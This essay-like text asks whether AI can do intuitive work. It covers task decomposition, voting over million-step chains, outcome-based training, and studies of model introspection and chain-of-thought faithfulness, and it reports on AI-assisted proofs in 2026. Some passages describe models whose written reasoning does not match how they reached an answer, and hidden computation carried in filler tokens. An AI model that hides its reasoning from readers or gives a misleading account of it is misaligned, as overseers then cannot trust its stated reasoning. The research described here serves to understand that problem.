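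### Can a problem lose something when people divide it?

Another objection compares the mind to a meeting where most people listen quietly until something comes up that they know about. When someone proposes an idea, a colleague who tried it last week can interrupt to say that it doesn't work, then go back to listening. In factored cognition, each person delivers a report and leaves. In the relay, whoever wrote the faulty line might have recognised its effects an hour later, but by then they were no longer involved.

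Engineering teams run into the same difficulty. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software that reads its signal, or the customer may never have needed such a precise laser. Noticing either possibility takes someone who knows a fair amount about the laser, the software and the customer.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought experience in companies should have settled the matter before Ought ran any experiments. Suppose a business owner who doesn't know the law works on a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects one person who knows both to write a better contract than the two together, even though people have had centuries to work out how to divide the job.

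He accepts that many problems divide well, since factories depend on it. But he argues that a general method for solving problems must succeed on every part of a large problem, because a single part that people can't divide without losing sight of a crucial consideration could ruin the result. If a project had 100 parts, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of dividing cleanly, all of them would divide cleanly only about 37 per cent of the time.

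Shah replied that companies are a poor guide. People in a company have different ambitions, whereas copies of one AI system could all be trying to do the same thing. Designers could also work out a good procedure once and have every copy follow it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said that if so much depended on them, they should be at the centre of the proposal and researchers should be testing them. He was less persuaded by the point about ambitions, because he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had trouble coordinating. The difficulty was that it is hard to know what someone else's part of the work requires.

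The relay experiment doesn't show which of them is right. A participant told Wentworth that the successes came when one strong player ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. But Goldhaber and Evans describe players quickly building on one another's work in a problem about prize strings. Before the experiment, Shah predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems.

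Even if Harth and Wentworth are right, their objections apply to only one way of building AI, and machine learning might still acquire the skills that are hard to break into small steps. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that makes its judgements in a single pass. Such a judgement is very much like one of Harth's primitives, and the network learned to make it from far more examples than a worker with ten minutes could study.

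### The arithmetic of long chains

Another weakness of small steps is that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

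One remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. The majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.99, this comes to 0.9997, so the error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74 per cent of the time, but a chain of a million steps would still almost certainly fail.

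Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stronger rule. Their system, MAKER, keeps asking a language model for the next step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one rival, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 0.99, the error rate is about one in a million with a lead of three votes and about one in 100 million with a lead of four. The lead needed for a given chance of overall success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a very long task needs few extra votes per step.

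This works only because the steps are small. If each worker had to produce 1,000 steps before the vote, two answers would almost never match exactly, and the number of attempts needed to get enough correct ones would rise exponentially with the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading language models, working alone, had managed about six disks, or 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

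MAKER made a fresh request to the model for every move. Each request gave the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and asked for the next move and the resulting positions. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and fairly cheap and which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length. MAKER required a lead of three votes for each move and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

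Voting helps only if the model's mistakes vary. Suppose that on one step it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes then reduces the chance of getting that step right from 40 to 23 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, so they discarded these instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of steps on which the model was wrong twice in a row. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

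*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a later theoretical analysis, places MAKER within a general principle. It argues that dividing a long task and cross-checking the pieces can keep errors close to zero. Its mathematics assumes that the checks are sound, and it explicitly excludes debates between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confident but wrong. Ought's film reviews, where judges tended to believe false claims, look more like those debates than like the Towers of Hanoi.

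### Who finds the steps?

The solution to the Towers of Hanoi was known long before MAKER. For an even number of disks, the solver alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move with another disk. A programmer can write this in a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan, separately from whether they could think of one. The models tended to suggest the same strategy when nobody supplied it, but the puzzle is famous, so they may have seen the solution in training.

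The experiment therefore answers a common complaint about language models, that small errors must eventually ruin any long piece of work. It didn't test whether a model could find the steps for a problem that nobody has solved. Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to divide. In a preliminary attempt to have the model do the dividing, they used some requests to propose ways of splitting a task and others to vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, for which people already have a well-known method.

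AI systems can be bad at dividing up work when they lack knowledge of the field. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes a system that planned inspections of electrical equipment. The part that divided up the work had little knowledge of power networks, so it often split an area into meaningless sub-areas or scheduled inspections of equipment that did not exist. The rest of the system then wasted effort on these tasks.

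Stronger models also benefit when people tell them what to look for. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can discover scientific mechanisms, gave its best performer, Claude Fable 5.1, a set of questions about the insights it was supposed to reach. Its score for scientific insight rose by 32.5 per cent on a problem about neural activity and 15.8 per cent on one about a fusion reactor. There were only two problems, and some of the gain may have come from the questions showing the model how to score well. Still, asking the right question is a large part of what people mean by insight, and the model did better when it was given the questions.

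### Rewarding answers instead of steps

Engineers can train a model to solve problems without first working out the steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and the use of a set format, but not any particular way of reasoning.

In a simplified example of the method, the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, and the training procedure subtracts the average score, 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the words of the right attempts more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A right attempt may contain useless steps, and the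 procedure reinforces those too. But useless steps also turn up in wrong attempts, where the procedure makes them less likely, so over many problems the two effects tend to cancel out.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school competition to 71 per cent, with one attempt at each. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to go back and check its work, although DeepSeek had not told it to. Before this training, the model had learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including many solutions that people had written. Reinforcement learning selected and combined methods that the model could already produce at least occasionally.

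Feedback on individual steps can still help. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two programs to score solutions, one using people's judgements of 800,000 steps and the other using final answers alone. Each program then chose the best of many attempts at the same mathematics problems. The program trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, and the other for 72 per cent. A language model had written the steps, and people only judged them. DeepSeek later reported that it had trouble scoring individual steps, partly because steps are hard to define in general reasoning.

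Rewarding only the answer has a different limit, which is that the model must sometimes succeed, either on the problem itself or on easier ones that lead up to it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of containing a success. If it never solves the problem, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The MIT Press Reader's point that people solving insight problems often can't tell whether they are getting closer therefore partly applies here, although training on outcomes does not need a measure of progress.

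This kind of training also loses much of what attracted Christiano and Ought to small steps. People who divide up a task themselves know what each part is for, but when a model finds its own way to the answer, they have to work that out from what it writes.

### What a chain of thought shows

A chain of thought is part of the computation that produces the answer. If a model working out 12 × 17 writes that 10 × 17 is 170 and 2 × 17 is 34, it can add them in the next line. People can read these intermediate results and sometimes find the exact line where a solution went wrong. But the text doesn't show the workings of what Harth calls primitives, such as how the network got from 10 × 17 to 170 or why it split 12 into 10 and 2.

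The steps a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought and let the models continue. On some kinds of question the final answer often changed, which suggests the model was relying on the text. On others it rarely changed, so the model had probably reached the answer in some other way.

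Jacob Pfau and colleagues went further in 2024 by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. After special training, a small model could use the dots to solve certain artificial problems that it could not solve when answering at once. The dots contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network extra places to calculate. Ordinary language models did not gain this ability without the training, so the experiment shows that hidden reasoning of this kind is possible but not that it is common.

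R1-Zero's chains of thought also show that useful steps don't have to be easy to read. They often switched between languages in the middle of a solution. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but the results slightly worse.

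## Can an AI system notice its own hidden processing?

The sceptic argues that intuitive work depends on noticing the results of unconscious processing. The neonatal nurses could not say why a baby worried them, but they noticed the worry and could order a test. Most of what a language model computes also never appears in its text, even when it writes a chain of thought. If a model cannot detect and use the results of this hidden processing, it lacks an ability that people have. Researchers can investigate this without deciding whether models are conscious, by recording a network's activity, altering it, and checking whether the model's reports change.

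### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. A single unit in the model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any one time, and a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then worked out which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

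Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. The approximate path has a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

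When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but neither path carries a 1. The researchers also traced the model's answer in this conversation and found the same features, so it had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, and nothing in the training made the explanation match the method.

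The feature for last digits also activates in text that doesn't mention addition. For example, it became active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it leaves out a great deal. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and described the calculation differently. Those models represent numbers along a spiral and add them roughly as one adds hours on a clock face, which also differs from the method taught in school.

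Claude gave a plausible but wrong explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, so this failure does not set it apart from people. Also, Claude failed to explain a process, but the sceptic's premise requires only that a thinker notice the result.

### Putting a concept into the network

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested noticing more directly, in experiments that the company announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The full account is Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. As a language model processes a word, each layer adds to a long list of numbers, *h*, that later layers read. To find the pattern that represents dust, Lindsey recorded this list just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average list for other words:

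*v* = *h*(dust) − average *h*(other words)

He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activity, and asked whether it detected one. During the question and the answer, he added the pattern to the activity at one layer:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the injection. The word "dust" appeared nowhere in the text.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected something before writing the concept's name, and named the concept correctly. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have found out by reading its own output, as any observer could. The test is harder to pass by accident when the model is asked whether there was an injection instead of what it was thinking about. A stronger tendency to mention dust would produce the word "dust", but would not by itself produce the claim that something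 unusual had happened.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used a favourable injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answer, so it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the concept affected the model, but the model did not report anything. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Norman Maier's participants had similarly used the hint of the swinging cord without mentioning it. The model also did much worse when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything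 unusual but did not explain injection. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Injections might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials.

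In another test, closer to ordinary use, he gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in its reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on both its own earlier activity and the text of the conversation.

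### Could the reports be imitation?

Language models learn from a lot of writing in which people describe their inner lives, and engineers then train them to talk about themselves. A model could therefore write that it senses something odd even if nothing inside it corresponded to those words. In one case, a model said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 when it had actually used a different method.

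Injection is a good control because the training text can't reveal which concept a researcher will add. If a model names that concept, and makes no such report without an injection, imitation can't fully explain the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an argument that detecting an injection is the strongest existing test of this sort, because the pattern for a concept such as dust isn't directly connected to the idea of an injection. The control covers only detecting the injection and naming the concept. In one trial Claude compared an injected thought to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and Lindsey warns that details like this may be embellishment.

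Training clearly affects this ability. Models that had learned only to predict text gave many false alarms in Lindsey's test, and none did better than chance. Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model speaks as the assistant that its later training created.

Engineers can also train this skill. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model, with 7 billion weights, that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", which was not among its training examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a larger model that, after similar training, detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. It objects that such training may install a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing a general ability. This is a fair objection to using these models as evidence about ordinary ones, but it matters less to an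 engineer who wants a system that can report injected concepts, since a mechanism built for that task would be enough.

Ordinary models' detection may be quite crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that these could often detect that something had happened but not identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state at all or only react to an irregularity and then report it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence for the second possibility from models that could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to their input text.

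This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that models observe their own minds. It matters less here, because human hunches can be just as vague, as in Bowers's word puzzles, and a nurse's unease is about the baby, not her own mental state. An alarm could still prompt a second look without identifying what set it off. *Latent Introspection* also reports that a model could detect an injection made earlier in a conversation, after the researchers had stopped adding the pattern. The signal was in the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, so it may not always show up in what the model writes.

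### What a model can put into words

People cannot observe how they keep their balance, but they can describe an image in their mind or a plan they are making. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a study of whether language models have a similar division. The idea of such a division comes from global workspace theory. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processes at once.

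Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. They take no position on whether models have experiences. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the final layer, which determines the next word, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

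*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to output from what one particular text makes it output. The calculation gives each word in the model's vocabulary a pattern of activity, and the researchers can list the words whose patterns are strongest at any moment. The J-space is their name for the activity that can be made by combining a small number of these patterns. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

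In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern appeared in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70 per cent of 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step.

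They also tested whether activity outside the J-space had the same effect. For each unspoken concept, they separated the part of its representation inside the J-space from the larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials. So in this kind of reasoning, the answer depends mostly on the small part that the model can verbalise.

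Other tasks hardly use the J-space. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is. Claude broke its lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. They then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. Claude's answer changed to 65, but the same swap during the writing task did not move the line breaks.

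A similar test used a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The model could therefore use some information, such as the length of the line, before it was ready to report it, and a question was enough to make it reportable. But the length of a line is the result of a computation, not the steps that produced it. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the method showed 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively later layers, but not how the network got from 4 + 17 to 21. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, connect this limit with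 the story about carrying the 1. They suggest that the J-space has the same gap between what a system does and what it can say about its processing, but add that nobody has documented this well enough yet.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest patterns at each word, across many layers. Claude could still judge whether a review was positive and whether a sentence was grammatical. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at analogies and sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped less if it could write out the steps, presumably because the text then held what the J-space otherwise would have.

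Given this, the premise about noticing looks too broad. Quick recognition, which Simon thought was all there is to intuition, did not need the J-space, and the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained makes strong judgements without any words to report them in. The J-space was needed for combining unspoken results. Poincaré's insight that two branches of mathematics use the same transformations was presumably a task of this kind, but none of these experiments tested anything like it.

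The method can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. If something seems to be outside the J-space, the method may have missed it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the work on an open model.

### Sensing a mistake

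Outside a laboratory, where nobody injects concepts into a model, it would be more useful for the model to sense that its answer is about to be wrong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that when a model gave answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them were right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was also well calibrated on such questions after learning to predict text, but much less so after its training as an assistant. Such training seems to help models report injected concepts, so it does not affect all kinds of self-assessment in the same way.

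A well-calibrated model may still give no warning of a particular mistake. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A feeling of knowing may also not come from the knowledge itself. Lindsey notes that a Claude model appears to use one mechanism to judge whether it knows about a person or thing and another to retrieve the facts.

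In 2025 Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a simple program to read a reasoning model's internal activity and predict whether the answers the model reached partway through its reasoning were correct. The predictions were accurate, and the program could often make them before the model had finished writing an answer. When the researchers stopped the model once the program rated an answer as very likely to be correct, the model wrote 24 per cent less text with no loss of accuracy. The model was therefore not fully using the information its activity contained about whether its answers were correct.

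Models do worse when they have to predict their own success in words. In a December 2025 study, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked a range of language models how likely they were to succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. On long tasks, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. The students in Metcalfe's experiments were also overconfident.

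Gurnee and colleagues found newer hints of self-monitoring in the J-space. They told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, or some other concept, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the same model before its training as an assistant. These words never appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. The researchers only tentatively interpret them as the model registering its failure, because they could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

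In another test, the researchers asked Claude to choose between two goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then forced its answer to begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space immediately afterwards, but Claude still argued for the forced option 88 per cent of the time. When they forced it to begin with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

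## Have machines done work that was said to need intuition?

A mathematician often has to sense that an approach will fail even though every line written so far is correct. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, said in 2025 that AI lacked this ability, which he called a mathematical "smell". According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao found that flawed AI proofs often looked perfect, and that their errors were hard to spot but stupid once he had spotted them. He said AI struggled most with "knowing when it's made a wrong turn", and he did not see how anyone would get it to duplicate the human sense.

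He did not rule out machines having this ability. He said AlphaZero had a sense of smell for Go and chess positions, because it could tell which side a position favoured without being able to explain why. An AI system with the same sense for proofs could suggest splitting a problem in two and judge whether both parts were easier than the original and still likely to be true. Harth had described dividing a problem well as a skill in its own right.

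In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a real milestone, but he thought the comparison with the students was uneven because the systems could simulate several solvers interacting. "An AI can think as a crowd," he said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*. He added that AI struggled with anything outside the literature it had learned from.

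### Problems with secret answers

Harvard's *When you do the math, humans still rule* describes First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians set up to test AI on research problems whose solutions no model could have seen. They chose ten problems they had recently solved but not published, from fields as different as number theory and symplectic topology. They encrypted their solutions, none longer than about five pages, and released the problems on 5 February 2026, eight days before the solutions were due. In preliminary tests, the best publicly available models solved two of the ten.

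AI companies then tried the problems with their own internal systems. OpenAI at first thought six of its solutions were probably correct, but later said one was wrong. Google DeepMind also reported six correct solutions, based on the majority verdict of the experts it consulted. OpenAI's retraction fits Tao's complaint, since a faulty proof had looked good enough to announce.

The second batch of ten problems had stricter rules. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the organisers tested four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and asked experts to referee the results. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees considered essentially flawless or needing only minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

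Seven out of ten is the combined score of four systems, so a single system may have done much worse. If each had a 26 per cent chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others, at least one would solve it about 70 per cent of the time. The systems were probably not independent, since they tend to do well on the same problems, but the calculation illustrates how much several attempts can raise a combined score.

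Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, keeps a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, called FrontierMath Tier 4. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch released the collection in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.

The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 conjectures, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the unsolved ones as a test that requires "original insight rather than mere computation". Epoch gave Astra 68 open Erdős problems. Astra solved two (3 per cent) within the fixed budget and reportedly five (7 per cent) across all attempts.

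Part of this gap comes from selection, because people have already solved the easier Erdős problems. But solvers also had more information about the First Proof problems. They knew that a proof existed and would fit on about five pages, so it was worth persisting with a short argument that nearly worked. With an open problem, the conjecture may be false, or a proof may need mathematics that does not exist yet, so it is much harder to decide when to give up, and Tao's sense of smell matters more.

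### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had overturned a conjecture of Erdős about points in a plane. The question is how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has *n* − 1 such pairs. A large square grid has about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours and every pair involves two points. If the grid's spacing is 1/5 instead, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total rises to about 6*n*. Finer grids do better still, but only slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the largest possible number of pairs would grow like

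*n*¹⁺ᵉ

with *e* shrinking towards zero as *n* increases. OpenAI's model found arrangements that beat this.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. People had believed the conjecture for decades, so anyone following the field's shared intuition would have tried to prove it.

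In September OpenAI claimed a much more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a place where some quantity becomes infinite. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars.

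OpenAI says it took on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Those rivals included Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who were using both companies' AI tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer using the same approach as theirs. Some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. In November many people considered OpenAI's result credible, but it had not been formally recognized. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

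OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results). In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) writes that he downloaded all the proofs OpenAI had supplied in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and found them internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand them. Weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to work out which results were correct and which mattered, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*.

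The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both concern the distribution of prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*, and the size of its error depends on where a certain function, the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about

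*x*^θ

where θ is the largest real part that any of these zeros has, or comes close to having. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that θ is less than 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, says that θ is exactly 1/2 for the zeros that matter here. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, a θ of 0.9 would allow an error of about 10⁹⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10⁵⁰.

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He found it with an internal version of Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run it through several independent checkers, including some written in other programming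 languages. A checker can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in it, so the organisations also certified that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Within days, a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

So the theorem is almost certainly true, but mathematicians did not yet understand the proof. By December no journal had published a complete account that a person could read, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news also came of a very long draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considered it credible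 and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit.

### What forecasters expected

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof, including people with excellent mathematical judgement. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to one. In mid-October, Tao said that a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

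Claude's forecast was no better. When someone asked it how likely such a proof was within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Claude erred in the opposite direction from the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested, which had all been overconfident about their own tasks.

These forecasts were about how soon AI would improve, a subject where, by Kahneman and Klein's standards, it is hard to learn good intuitions. So they don't show that Tao's sense of which proofs will work is unreliable. But they are a reason not to treat a mathematician's feeling that a problem needs human insight as evidence that machines cannot solve it.

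### Good judgement or a great deal of search?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they involved anything like intuition. Perhaps a company with 10,000 agents and a program that checks proofs can just keep trying until a proof passes.

Searching through many attempts can make up for somewhat poorer judgement, but only if that judgement is already fairly good. Suppose a proof depends on 50 choices, such as which known theorem to use next, and a system makes each of them well with probability *p*. If a single mistake ruins the proof, the chance of success is *p*⁵⁰. When *p* is 0.5, this is about one in a thousand trillion, and even 10,000 attempts are almost certain to fail. When *p* is 0.8, a single attempt succeeds about once in 70,000 tries, and 10,000 attempts have a 13 per cent chance of producing a success. A system with a *p* of 0.96 has the same chance in a single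 attempt. In this simple model, making 10,000 times as many attempts helps about as much as raising *p* by a fifth. Real proofs are more forgiving, because a solver can back out of a bad choice.

That judgement can come from outside the model. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI knew that capable people thought a solution was within reach. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes a similar incident, in which a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. A published proof shows which approach works, and improving its numbers is a much narrower task than finding the approach.

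The cost of the Navier–Stokes effort suggests that it involved a lot of search. Each million dollars spread over 10,000 agents is $100 per agent, about the cost of one First Proof problem. So OpenAI spent roughly enough on this one question to pay for several thousand First Proof attempts, or more. The agents presumably built on one another's work, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many promising routes they abandoned or why.

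Alpöge's note gives a more detailed account of who contributed what to the Riemann proof, though it is one participant's recollection. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In Stepanov's setting the task is to show that an equation has at most a certain number of solutions, *N*. He constructed a polynomial of degree *D* that equals zero at every solution, and does so *m* times over, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so

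*mN* ≤ *D*

and a large *m* gives a tight limit on *N*. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. This had blocked the method from working on ordinary primes.

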